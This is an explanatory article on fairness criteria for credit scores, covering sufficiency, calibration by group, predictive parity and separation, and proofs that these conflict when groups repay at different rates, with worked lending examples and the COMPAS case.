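# Sufficiency and predictive parity in credit scoring, and their conflict with separation

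## From credit score to lending decision

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt, based on records of past borrowing. Lenders use the scores to decide whom to lend to and how much to charge, so a score that works differently for different groups can shut some people out of housing or make their loans more expensive.

Sufficiency and separation are two of the main tests of whether a credit score treats groups fairly. Sufficiency requires that a given score indicate the same chance of repayment in every group. Separation requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and that the same hold for applicants who would default. When groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a lender cannot in general satisfy both.

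### What a score predicts

VantageScore and FICO are the two widely available families of credit score in the United States. VantageScore 4.0 makes a good example because its maker has published a fair amount about it. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, describe it as a number from 300 to 850 that predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any account within the next two years. Finkelstein (2026), in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*, reported the arrival of a 5.0 model in July. Version 4.0 was used for more than 20% of the mortgages that went into securities in October 2026, up from 5% a month earlier, according to the company's own figures, cited by Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

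Because delinquency on any account counts, someone who pays the mortgage on time but falls three months behind on a credit card is classed as delinquent. The score is therefore a forecast about a person's debts in general. A lender considering a new loan reasonably treats that forecast as evidence about the new loan, although the score does not specifically predict whether the person will repay it.

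A credit score is calculated from the credit report, the file that a credit bureau keeps on a person's accounts and payments. According to VantageScore (2017), payment history contributed 41% of the 4.0 score, utilization (the share of available credit that a person is using) 20%, the age and mix of accounts 20%, new credit 11%, balances 6% and available credit 2%. Those weights predate at least one change. VantageScore stopped using medical collections in January 2023, according to its *Lender FAQs*. Rent and utility payments affect the score only if someone reports them to the bureaus. Bakker and colleagues note that the bureaus may not use information from outside the credit report, such as race, income, address or age.

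To build the model, the company took 15 million anonymized files from each of the three national bureaus, covering 2014 to 2016, and checked which borrowers defaulted within 24 months. It kept the attributes that best predicted default and sorted consumers into seven segments, with separate scorecards for people with thin or dormant files. It used machine learning to help develop the scorecards for people with limited histories, but the finished formula is static.

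*Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2025) explains that FICO and VantageScore both come from logit models, a standard kind of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and that the score is a rescaling of the log odds of default, not a probability. If odds are written as the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting, a fixed number of points multiplies them by a fixed factor. As an invented example, suppose that 100 points multiply the odds by four and that people with a score of 600 repay at odds of four to one. Then 20% of people at 600 default, compared with 50% at 500, about 6% at 700 and about 1.5% at 800. A 100-point drop therefore adds 30 percentage points of risk for someone at 600 but only about four for someone at 800.

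The default rate at a given score changes with the economy, although the ranking of consumers is fairly stable. VantageScore reports that default risk in the 621–640 band was 55% lower in its March 2020 sample than in its March 2009 sample. Lenders therefore rely on odds charts, which list the default rates observed at each score.

Credit scores are good predictors of default, but not close to perfect. Credit modellers often measure how well a score ranks borrowers with the Gini statistic, which is 0 for a random ordering and 100 for a perfect one. VantageScore reported a Gini of 73.1 for VantageScore 4.0 on new mortgages, which means that a randomly chosen borrower who pays will score higher than a randomly chosen borrower who defaults about 87 times in 100. Because the ranking is wrong in the other 13, any workable cut-off approves some borrowers who will default and rejects some who would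 have repaid.

### Cut-offs and prices

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is a cut-off, the lowest score at which the lender approves. The best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fair machine learning, show that if the two mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to predict the good outcome whenever its probability exceeds one half. Lending to a defaulter usually costs far more than missing a good customer, so the lender should require a higher probability of repayment. If a lender gains *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* on one that defaults, it breaks even on an applicant whose probability of repaying is *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of $200 and a loss of $600, that is 75%. On the invented scale above, the cut-off would be a score of about 580.

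Many lenders also vary the price. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, charge upfront fees that depend partly on the borrower's score. Fannie Mae (2026) sets its fees in a matrix of "loan-level price adjustments". Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), says on its *Credit Scores* page that the two companies aligned these fees across Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 on 30 September 2026. As Rodriguez points out, if a borrower's two scores differ, the price of the same mortgage may now depend on which score the lender picks.

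A price grid works like a series of cut-offs, where a borrower who misses one gets a slightly worse price. Lenders commonly sort VantageScore 4.0 scores into four bands: subprime (up to 600), near prime (601 to 660), prime (661 to 780), and superprime (above 780). A 25-point difference matters more when it moves a borrower into a different band, and may matter very little within the lowest and highest bands. The New York Fed judges that a rise from 525 to 550 is unlikely to improve a borrower's access to credit much, and that lenders treat scores of 800 and 825 as effectively the same.

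A scoring model can therefore disadvantage a group in two ways, which *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) calls access (the acceptance rate) and cost (the interest rate). Most formal work on fairness deals with access, because a yes-or-no decision fits in a small table.

### The four-cell table

Among 1,000 hypothetical applicants from one group, 800 would repay a loan. The lender approves 800 applicants, of whom 720 repay. It refuses the other 200, and 80 of those would have repaid.

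| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all applicants who would repay, here 80%, and moving the cut-off does not change it. Two of the cells hold mistakes, which hurt people differently. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, observe that people wrongly refused lose a chance to improve their social and economic position, while people who receive a loan they cannot repay end up in debt and find later borrowing harder.

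Four rates summarize the table. Repayment is the positive outcome in each, so a "true positive" is an approved applicant who repays and a "false positive" is an approved applicant who defaults.

| Rate | Counted among | Share who | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Approved applicants | Repay | 720 / 800 | 90% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | Refused applicants | Would have repaid | 80 / 200 | 40% |
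| True positive rate (TPR) | Would-be repayers | Get approval | 720 / 800 | 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Would-be defaulters | Get approval | 80 / 200 | 40% |

PPV and FOR, read along the rows, give the repayment rate among applicants who received the same decision. A loan officer reviewing approved loans wants the PPV, which is the share of approved borrowers who repaid. TPR and FPR, read down the columns, give the approval rate among applicants with the same repayment outcome. An applicant who would have repaid every instalment has more reason to care about the TPR, since it is the chance that the lender approves such a person.

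In this example PPV equals TPR and FOR equals FPR, but only because the lender approves as many people as would repay. With a stricter cut-off, the rates differ. Suppose the lender approves only 600 of the same 1,000 applicants, and 576 of them repay. PPV rises to 96% and FPR drops to 12%, and both changes look like improvements. But TPR falls to 72%, because 224 of the 800 people who would repay are now refused a loan. FOR rises to 56%, because the refused group now includes 200 fairly good risks who scored just below the new cut-off.

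Of those 200 people, 72% would have repaid, slightly below the 75% at which a lender that gains $200 on a repaid loan and loses $600 on a default breaks even. Rejecting them therefore raises its profit from $96,000 to $100,800. If a default loses the lender only $400, the looser cut-off, which accepts them, earns more, $112,000 against $105,600. The same score and the same applicants thus produce quite different error rates depending on the lender's costs, even before any groups are compared.

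A real lender never sees the whole table because it learns who repaid only among the people it approved. This problem is known as selective labels, and Hurlin and colleagues count it among the possible sources of unfairness in scoring models. The lender can calculate PPV from its own records, but the FOR depends entirely on what refused applicants would have done. The base rate also depends on this, as do TPR and FPR, whose denominators include refused applicants. Reporting these last four figures for actual lending requires either an assumption about the refused applicants or some other record of how they handled debt.

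### Three criteria for comparing groups

To compare groups, an analyst fills in one table per group and checks which rates match. *Classification* reduces the dozens of criteria in the literature to essentially three, which take the following forms for a yes-or-no decision.

- Independence holds when the lender approves the same share of applicants in every group.
- Separation, also called equalized odds, holds when would-be repayers have the same chance of approval in every group and would-be defaulters do too, so that TPR and FPR are both equal.
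- Sufficiency holds when applicants who received the same decision are equally likely to repay in every group, so that PPV and FOR are both equal.

All three also apply to the score itself, before any cut-off. Writers often use weaker versions. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPR, and predictive parity, in its common form, requires only equal PPV. The labels are also used inconsistently. For example, the formula that Kozodoi and colleagues give for sufficiency at a cut-off requires equal PPV but not equal FOR.

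Independence, unlike the other two criteria, ignores repayment. Suppose a second group of 1,000 applicants also has a base rate of 80%, and a lender approves 800 of them by lottery. The approval rate is the same as in the first group, so independence holds. But all four rates in the second group are 80%, because a lottery carries no information about who will repay. Approved borrowers there default twice as often as in the first group (20% against 10%), and applicants who would repay are less likely to get a loan (80% against 90%). Sufficiency and separation are therefore both violated. *Classification* makes a similar point about a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in only one. The carelessly chosen hires perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record that the company created.

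### When default is the positive outcome

Papers on this subject differ in which outcome they call positive, so readers have to check. Many papers on credit risk label default as positive because scoring models predict delinquency. A positive prediction is then a prediction of default and leads to a refusal. This reverses false positives and false negatives, which *Classification* calls "a frequent source of terminological confusion", and changes the meaning and value of every rate in the original example.

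| Rate | If repayment is positive | If default is positive |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | Approved applicants who repay: 90% | Refused applicants who would default: 60% |
| FOR | Refused applicants who would have repaid: 40% | Approved applicants who default: 10% |
| TPR | Would-be repayers approved: 90% | Would-be defaulters refused: 60% |
| FPR | Would-be defaulters approved: 40% | Would-be repayers refused: 10% |

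Each figure in the last column is 100% minus a figure from a different row of the middle column. For example, the 10% FPR is 100% minus the 90% TPR. Separation (equal TPR and equal FPR across groups) therefore holds under both conventions or neither, and so does sufficiency (equal PPV and equal FOR). The weaker versions, which require only one equal rate, depend on the convention. Equal TPR means that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in each group if repayment is positive, but that people who would default are refused at the same rate if default is positive. Similarly, if a paper counts default as positive and finds equal PPV across groups, refused applicants are equally risky in each group, but approved borrowers may not repay at the same rate.

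## What makes a score sufficient

Write *Y* for repayment (1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not), *R* for the score and *A* for the applicant's group. The score is sufficient when

P(*Y* | *R*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *R*).

The left side is the chance of repayment given both the score and the group, and the right side is the chance given the score alone. If the two are equal, a lender who knows the score learns nothing more about repayment from the applicant's group.

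On the invented scale used earlier, people with a score of 600 repay 80% of the time and people with a score of 500 repay 50% of the time. Suppose this is true in both of the following groups.

| | Group 1 applicants | Of whom repay | Group 2 applicants | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 600 | 800 | 640 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Score 500 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

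The score is sufficient even though the groups' base rates differ by 12 percentage points, because the whole difference comes from how many people in each group have each score, which sufficiency does not restrict.

The term echoes the "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. For example, the number of heads in a run of coin tosses is enough to estimate how often the coin lands heads, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. The fairness criterion is narrower, because a sufficient score has to capture only what the applicant's group would add to the forecast and may discard much other information about repayment.

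Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use a loan example to show when a score is sufficient. In their model, race affects repayment only through the applicant's credit rating, so a score that re-expresses the rating is sufficient. The loan's interest rate also affects repayment but is unrelated to race. A score that mixes the rating with the interest rate is generally not sufficient, because two people with the same score can have different ratings, and their race helps predict whose rating is better. The exception is a score equal to the quantity through which the rating and the interest rate together determine the chance of repayment. In practice that quantity is unknown, so a model has to estimate it from data.

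### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated by group when people given a repayment probability of *r* do repay at a rate of *r*, whichever group they belong to:

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = *r* for every score *r* and group *a*.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because the repayment rate at each score is then the same in every group. A sufficient score need not be calibrated, since a score such as 600 is not a probability, but relabelling can make it so. This means replacing each score with the repayment rate of the people who have it, so that 600 might become 0.80 and 500 might become 0.50. If the score is sufficient, that rate is the same in every group, so a single conversion works for everyone. Two scores with the same repayment rate merge into one, and the merged pool still repays at that rate in each group. The relabelled score is therefore calibrated by group,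 and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) treats the two properties as equivalent up to relabelling.

Lenders' odds charts are relabellings of this kind. If a recession raises default rates at every score by the same amount in both groups, the old chart is no longer calibrated, but the score is still sufficient and a new chart will restore calibration.

The average calibrated score in a group therefore equals the group's base rate, as the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* shows. In the table above, the relabelled scores average 0.74 in Group 1 and 0.62 in Group 2.

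Calibration across the whole population is a much weaker property than sufficiency. Suppose everyone in two equal-sized groups receives a score of 0.80, and 85% of the first group and 75% of the second repay. Overall, 80% repay, so the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. But it is five points too low for the first group and five points too high for the second, so it is not sufficient.

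Some writers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call sufficiency "calibration". They point out that if a score equals each person's true risk, one minus that score is also calibrated in their sense, although it ranks the safest people as the riskiest. The relabelling would correct the order, but a lender who took the scores at face value would approve the riskiest applicants and reject the safest.

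### Two meanings of predictive parity

A yes-or-no decision *D* is a score with two values, so replacing *R* with *D* in the definition gives the two conditions set out earlier: equal PPV, P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1), and equal FOR, P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 0).

Baer and colleagues use "predictive parity" for the two conditions together. So do Benger and Ligett, though they acknowledge that other authors mean equal PPV alone. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology", and here the choice of definition can change whether a score is judged to satisfy predictive parity.

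The lender in the four-cell table approved 800 of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 90% and an FOR of 40%. Suppose that in a second group of 1,000 it approves only 400, of whom 360 repay, and that 360 of the 600 it refuses would also have repaid. PPV is 90% in both groups, so the lender passes the looser test. It fails the strict test because 60% of the refused applicants in the second group would have repaid, compared with 40% in the first. It has turned away half of the second group's good borrowers. Because of selective labels, a lender can run only the looser test on its own loan book.

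The strict version also determines how many people the lender approves. A group's base rate is a weighted average of its PPV and FOR, with the approval rate as the weight:

base rate = approval rate × PPV + (1 − approval rate) × FOR.

If PPV is 90% and FOR is 40%, a group with a base rate of 80% must have an approval rate of 80%, and a group with a base rate of 70% must have an approval rate of 60%. A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity in either sense, because a single cut-off will generally leave PPV and FOR unequal across groups.

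### Why accurate models come close to sufficiency

A model trained only to predict repayment tends to become sufficient even when no one requires it to. The two groups from earlier both receive a score of 0.80 but repay at 85% and 75%. Changing their scores to 0.85 and 0.75 would reduce their average squared error by 0.05², or 0.0025. If a model's error is already close to the minimum, few large corrections of this kind can remain.

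Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They measure two gaps, each averaged over the population. The sufficiency gap is the absolute difference between the repayment rate at a person's score and the repayment rate at that score within the person's own group. The calibration gap is the absolute difference between the score itself and that within-group rate. In the example, both gaps are 0.05. The theorem states that

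larger of the two gaps ≤ 4 √((*L*(*R*) − *L*\*) / *κ*).

Here *L*(*R*) is the model's expected loss, or average prediction error over the population. *L*\* is the expected loss of the best possible forecast that uses both the applicant's features and group. The difference is the excess loss. The constant *κ* depends on how the loss function penalises errors, and is 1 for squared error.

The theorem applies to any score, however the lender produced it, but the loss function must meet three conditions. An error of size *e* must produce a loss of at least *κe*². The loss must belong to the Bregman divergences, a family of functions for which the true probability is the best forecast on average. The best forecast must also be a stationary point of the expected loss, so that small changes to it bring no first-order improvement. Squared error meets all three conditions, as does logistic loss, the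 usual choice for credit models.

For squared error, the bound on the calibration gap follows from a short argument. Among people with the same score and group, the actual repayment rate is the average of their best forecasts, so the calibration error is the average difference between those forecasts and the score. Averaged over the population, the size of this error is at most the root-mean-square difference between the best forecast and the score, which equals the square root of the excess loss. The bound on the sufficiency gap has a larger constant because its proof takes more steps.

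The bound is fairly loose. In the example the excess loss is 0.0025, so the theorem allows gaps of up to 0.20, four times their actual size. An excess loss of 0.01 would allow gaps of up to 0.40, which guarantees very little. The bound is also looser for smaller groups, and other things equal, it doubles when a group is a quarter the size.

Because of the square root, the gaps also shrink slowly as training data grows. Liu and colleagues construct a prediction problem in which the excess loss is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but the gaps are inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the excess loss by a factor of about 100 and the gaps by a factor of about ten. They prove that no other learning method would do substantially better in the worst case with the same data.

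Their experimental results were better than the worst case. They trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When the model could use every feature, including race and gender, its scores were close to calibrated by both race and gender. When they removed the group variable, the scores were only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The sufficiency gap shrank as they added training examples and grew as they removed features. However, overlapping intervals can hide modest differences, and the models predicted income, not repayment. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce sufficiency, but they don't show how close any particular credit score comes to it.

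### When the model cannot use the group

The benchmark *L*\* belongs to a forecast that knows the applicant's group. American credit bureaus may not use race in their scores, so a credit score may be unable to reach it. For squared error, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts:

- the loss from having limited training data;
- the loss from using a model too simple to express the best forecast from the permitted features;
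- the variation in repayment between groups among people whose permitted features are identical.

More data reduces the first part and a more flexible model reduces the second, but neither reduces the third. Suppose that the groups repaying at 85% and 75% have indistinguishable credit files. The best a model can do using only the files is to score everyone 0.80, and the five-point error will remain however much data the lender collects. With a cut-off of 82%, the lender would refuse every member of the group that repays 85% of the time.

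Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend without taking gender into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. The score therefore overstated women's risk, and a judge who relied on it would have detained some women while releasing riskier men. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools to avoid this.

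A model that cannot use group membership directly can still be sufficient if membership doesn't help predict repayment once the lender has the rest of the file, or if the model can infer membership from the file and adjust for it. Flexible models are better at this, and Hurlin and colleagues describe "triangulation", in which nonlinear combinations of permitted features act as a proxy for the protected one. Where group membership does help predict repayment, removing all information about it from the file will tend to make the score less sufficient.

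### A sufficient score that refuses good borrowers

A very poor score can also satisfy sufficiency. For example, a lender might ignore credit files and score everyone by the average repayment rate in their neighbourhood. In Northside 80% of applicants repay, in Southside 60% do, and within each neighbourhood the two groups repay at the same rate. Group 1 has 1,000 applicants, 800 of them in Northside, and Group 2 has 1,000, 800 of them in Southside.

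Everyone in Northside has a score of 0.80 and everyone in Southside has a score of 0.60. In both groups, people repay at exactly the rate their score predicts, so the score is calibrated by group and therefore sufficient. With a cut-off of 0.70, the lender approves everyone in Northside and refuses everyone in Southside. The strict form of predictive parity also holds, since in both groups 80% of approved applicants (the PPV) and 60% of refused applicants (the FOR) would repay. Yet the lender approves 84% of the Group 1 applicants who would repay and only 25% of those in Group 2.

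Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse black applicants, who tend to live in ZIP codes with high default rates. The bank deliberately bases its risk estimates on ZIP code alone and ignores everything else it knows about applicants. They compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. An inexperienced designer can produce the same result by accidentally leaving out important predictors.

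This strategy costs the bank profit. Suppose that credit files would divide Southside into two halves, one repaying at 90% and the other at 30%, and Northside into halves repaying at 95% and 65%, with the same split in both groups. The bank could then score each applicant by both file and neighbourhood. If it gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, it breaks even at a repayment rate of 70%.

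| | Neighbourhood score | File-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | All of Northside | The better half of each neighbourhood |
| Group 1 repayers approved | 84% | 62% |
| Group 2 repayers approved | 25% | 71% |
| Expected profit | $100,000 | $225,000 |

Both scores are sufficient for the same 2,000 people, but switching from one to the other reverses which group's good borrowers are more likely to get a loan. The neighbourhood score harms good borrowers in Southside and benefits weak ones in Northside. A Northside applicant with a 65% chance of repaying gets a loan because the neighbours are good risks, while a Southside applicant with a 90% chance does not.

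The trick works by averaging, and grouping people by neighbourhood is only one way to do it. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a decision maker can give low-risk and high-risk members of a group their average score and keep the scores calibrated. The lender then rejects the low-risk members if the average is below the cut-off, and accepts the high-risk members if it is above. In the extreme case the lender gives each person the average for their whole group, which Liu and colleagues call a "pathological" score that is nevertheless calibrated and sufficient. Here the group averages are 76% and 64%, so a cut-off of 70% would admit all of Group 1 and none of Group 2. Such cases show why lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call calibration across groups "a very weak requirement".

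A natural further requirement is that the lender's score be accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision makers should estimate risk from all the available data, including group membership where it helps, and then generally apply the same cut-off to everyone. That would rule out the neighbourhood score, which ignores the information in the credit files. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, a score close enough to the best forecast will be approximately sufficient, so on this view sufficiency is mostly a by-product of accuracy.

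The converse of the theorem is false, because a score can satisfy sufficiency without using all the relevant information. The neighbourhood score uses very little of it and satisfies sufficiency exactly, although Baer and colleagues describe sufficiency as a measure of how fully a prediction uses that information. Failing sufficiency shows that group membership would have improved the forecast, but even a crude score passes if group membership adds nothing to it.

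Requiring accuracy also has a limit, because a lender can only use the data it has. Suppose one group has much thinner credit files than another. The lender may use everything in those files and still produce scores bunched around the group's average. If that average is below the cut-off, the lender will refuse most of the group's good borrowers, much as happened in Southside. The score may be calibrated and may match the best forecast anyone could make from the same files. To tell the good risks from the bad, the lender would need more information, such as a record of rent payments.

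## Proofs that sufficiency and separation conflict

When base rates differ between groups, no realistic score can satisfy both sufficiency and separation. Psychologists who studied educational tests worked this out about 50 years ago. The conflict matters in lending because sufficiency alone allows a lender to refuse most of one group's good borrowers, which separation would prevent.

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers began to ask whether college admission and employment tests discriminated by race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if a single prediction line consistently predicts too high or too low for one group, which is close to requiring sufficiency. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little bias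 of this kind, although later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades. Critics, including the psychologist Robert Thorndike, objected that Cleary's definition ignored error rates, which can differ between groups when base rates do.

In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed the competing definitions of fairness as correlations. Let *c* be the correlation between group and outcome, and *v* the correlation between test score and outcome. A rule resembling sufficiency requires the correlation between group and score to be *c*/*v*, while a rule resembling separation requires it to be *c* × *v*. If *c* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.5, the first rule requires 0.4 and the second 0.1. The two agree only if *c* is 0 (outcome is uncorrelated with group) or *v* is 1 (the test predicts perfectly). Thorndike's criterion requires the correlation to equal *c*, which lies between the other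 two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

By 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had stated, for yes-or-no decisions, the conditions now called separation and sufficiency. Research on the subject then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the number of competing definitions and the lack of a clear way to choose between them.

The dispute returned in 2016 over COMPAS, the reoffending score. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked them on the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward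 County, Florida. At cut-offs of four or more on the ten-point scale, PPV was about the same for both groups, but error rates differed across the whole range of cut-offs. In these records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when reoffending rates differ in this way, error rates must also differ if PPV is equal.

### One lender and two groups

The same thing happens in lending. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 80% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 would repay. If the lender wants a PPV of 90% and an FOR of 40% in both groups, these base rates mean it must approve 800 people in Group 1 and 400 in Group 2. The left half of the table shows the result. In the right half, the lender instead has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% in both groups.

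| | Predictive parity, Group 1 | Predictive parity, Group 2 | Separation, Group 1 | Separation, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | 720 | 360 | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, default | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 240 | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, would default | 120 | 360 | 160 | 320 |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| FOR | 40% | 40% | 33.3% | 15.8% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
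| FPR | 40% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Under predictive parity, the lender refuses 40% of the good borrowers in Group 2 but only 10% of those in Group 1. Would-be defaulters in Group 1 are also four times as likely to get a loan as those in Group 2.

Separation removes both differences, but applicants who receive the same decision then have different repayment rates in each group. Among approved borrowers, 12.9% default in Group 2 and 5.3% in Group 1. A third of refused applicants in Group 1 would have repaid, about twice the share in Group 2. A lender who saw these figures would be tempted to tighten its standard for Group 2 and relax it for Group 1, which would break separation.

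The two halves of the table describe different decision rules, and a lender might not be able to build both from the same credit files. For instance, the separation rule predicts repayment better in Group 1, because it approves as many good borrowers as the other rule but half as many bad ones.

### Chouldechova's identity

A short piece of arithmetic explains why no choice of numbers would have made all the rates match. In a group with base rate *p*, approved repayers make up *p* × TPR of all applicants, and approved defaulters make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. The number of defaulters per repayer among approved applicants is therefore

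(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × TPR].

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Chouldechova counts reoffending as the positive outcome, but the identity holds under either convention because it only relates the four cells of the table to each other. The odds of repayment *p* / (1 − *p*) are 4 in Group 1 and 1.5 in Group 2, and under predictive parity the PPV of 90% makes the middle term 1/9 in both groups. The identity gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40% for Group 1 and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 10% for Group 2, as in the table.

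Suppose the lender keeps PPV at 90% and raises Group 2's TPR to 90% to match Group 1. Group 2's FPR then has to be 15%, still well below Group 1's 40%. In general, if two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their FPRs must be in proportion to their odds of repayment. They can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if the FPRs are zero. (A TPR of zero is a further exception, for a lender that approves only defaulters.)

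The identity also gives the size of the imbalance in the COMPAS case. The odds of reoffending were about 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPV, the ratio of FPR to TPR had to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, wherever Northpointe set the cut-off. Moving the cut-off could only change how much of the imbalance appeared in each error rate.

### A proof from average scores

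Chouldechova's proof concerns decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their conditions are calibration by group and balance. Balance means that repayers have the same average score in each group, and so do defaulters. It is weaker than separation, because two groups of repayers can have the same average score but different spreads of scores.

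Let *x* be the average score of a group's defaulters and *y* the average score of its repayers. The average over the whole group is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. If the score is calibrated, that average equals the base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

For Group 1, with a base rate of 80%, this simplifies to *x* = 4(1 − *y*). For Group 2, with a base rate of 60%, it becomes *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*). Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, but 4(1 − *y*) equals 1.5(1 − *y*) only when *y* is 1, and then *x* is 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, which means the score must predict perfectly.

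This happens because errors in a calibrated score must cancel out. Repayers score less than 1 and defaulters score more than 0 because the lender cannot tell them apart with certainty. Calibration requires the total shortfall among repayers to equal the total excess among defaulters. Group 1 has four repayers for each defaulter, so if its repayers average 0.90, a shortfall of 0.10 each, its defaulters must average 0.40. Group 2 has 1.5 repayers for each defaulter, so if its repayers also average 0.90, its defaulters must average 0.15.

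This proof does not depend on how the lender produced the scores. It applies to scores from a machine-learning model, a simple formula or a committee of loan officers, and to scoring rules that use the applicant's group or include some randomness.

Shifting the scores doesn't help either. Suppose the average score exceeds the base rate by the same amount in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that the conflict remains. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's cancels the shared error and leaves

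(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*y* − *x*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two base rates. If these differ, *y* − *x* must be 1, which again requires perfect prediction.

### A proof from conditional independence

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a more general proof in their textbook, which covers both decisions and scores and does not require scores to be probabilities. Sufficiency makes repayment *Y* independent of group *A* given the score *R*, and separation makes *R* independent of *A* given *Y*. They assume that every combination of group, score and outcome has a positive probability. If both conditions hold, a standard rule of probability implies that *A* is independent of *R* and *Y* taken together. *A* is therefore independent of *Y*, which means the groups have equal base rates. Sufficiency and separation therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ.

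The rule is easy to check for lending. Among people with a score of 600, some repay and some default.

1. By sufficiency, Group 1 makes up the same share of the repayers at 600 as of the defaulters at 600.
2. By separation, Group 1's share of the repayers at 600 equals its share of all repayers.
3. Also by separation, its share of the defaulters at 600 equals its share of all defaulters.

Group 1 must therefore make up the same share of all repayers as of all defaulters, which is possible only if the base rates are equal. In the lending example, Group 1 makes up 800 of the 1,400 repayers (57%) but 200 of the 600 defaulters (33%). No score can satisfy both criteria for these applicants if it gives any repayer and any defaulter the same value.

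This argument needs only one mixed score, so the textbook's positivity assumption is stronger than necessary for a yes-or-no outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola also avoid this assumption. They relabel a sufficient score so that it is calibrated within each group. The relabelled score still satisfies separation because the same conversion applies to everyone. It must therefore satisfy Kleinberg and colleagues' equations, which only a perfect score does.

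### The exceptions

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both criteria, but they don't guarantee it. The lender in the earlier example, which used a lottery in one group, violated both even though the groups repaid equally often. For a decision that is better than chance, equal base rates make the two criteria equivalent, because either one makes the four-cell table the same in both groups. For a score with more than two values, separation still implies sufficiency, but sufficiency doesn't imply separation. For example, everyone in one group might score 0.80, while half of the other group scores 0.70 and half scores 0.90. Both sets of scores can be calibrated with a base rate of 80%, but repayers' scores are distributed differently in the two groups.

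When base rates differ, only extreme decision rules come close to satisfying both sufficiency and separation. The table applies six such rules, all of which satisfy separation, to groups with base rates of 80% and 60%.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | PPV, Groups 1 and 2 | FOR, Groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Approve exactly the defaulters | 0% | 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
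| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 80%, 60% | Nobody refused |
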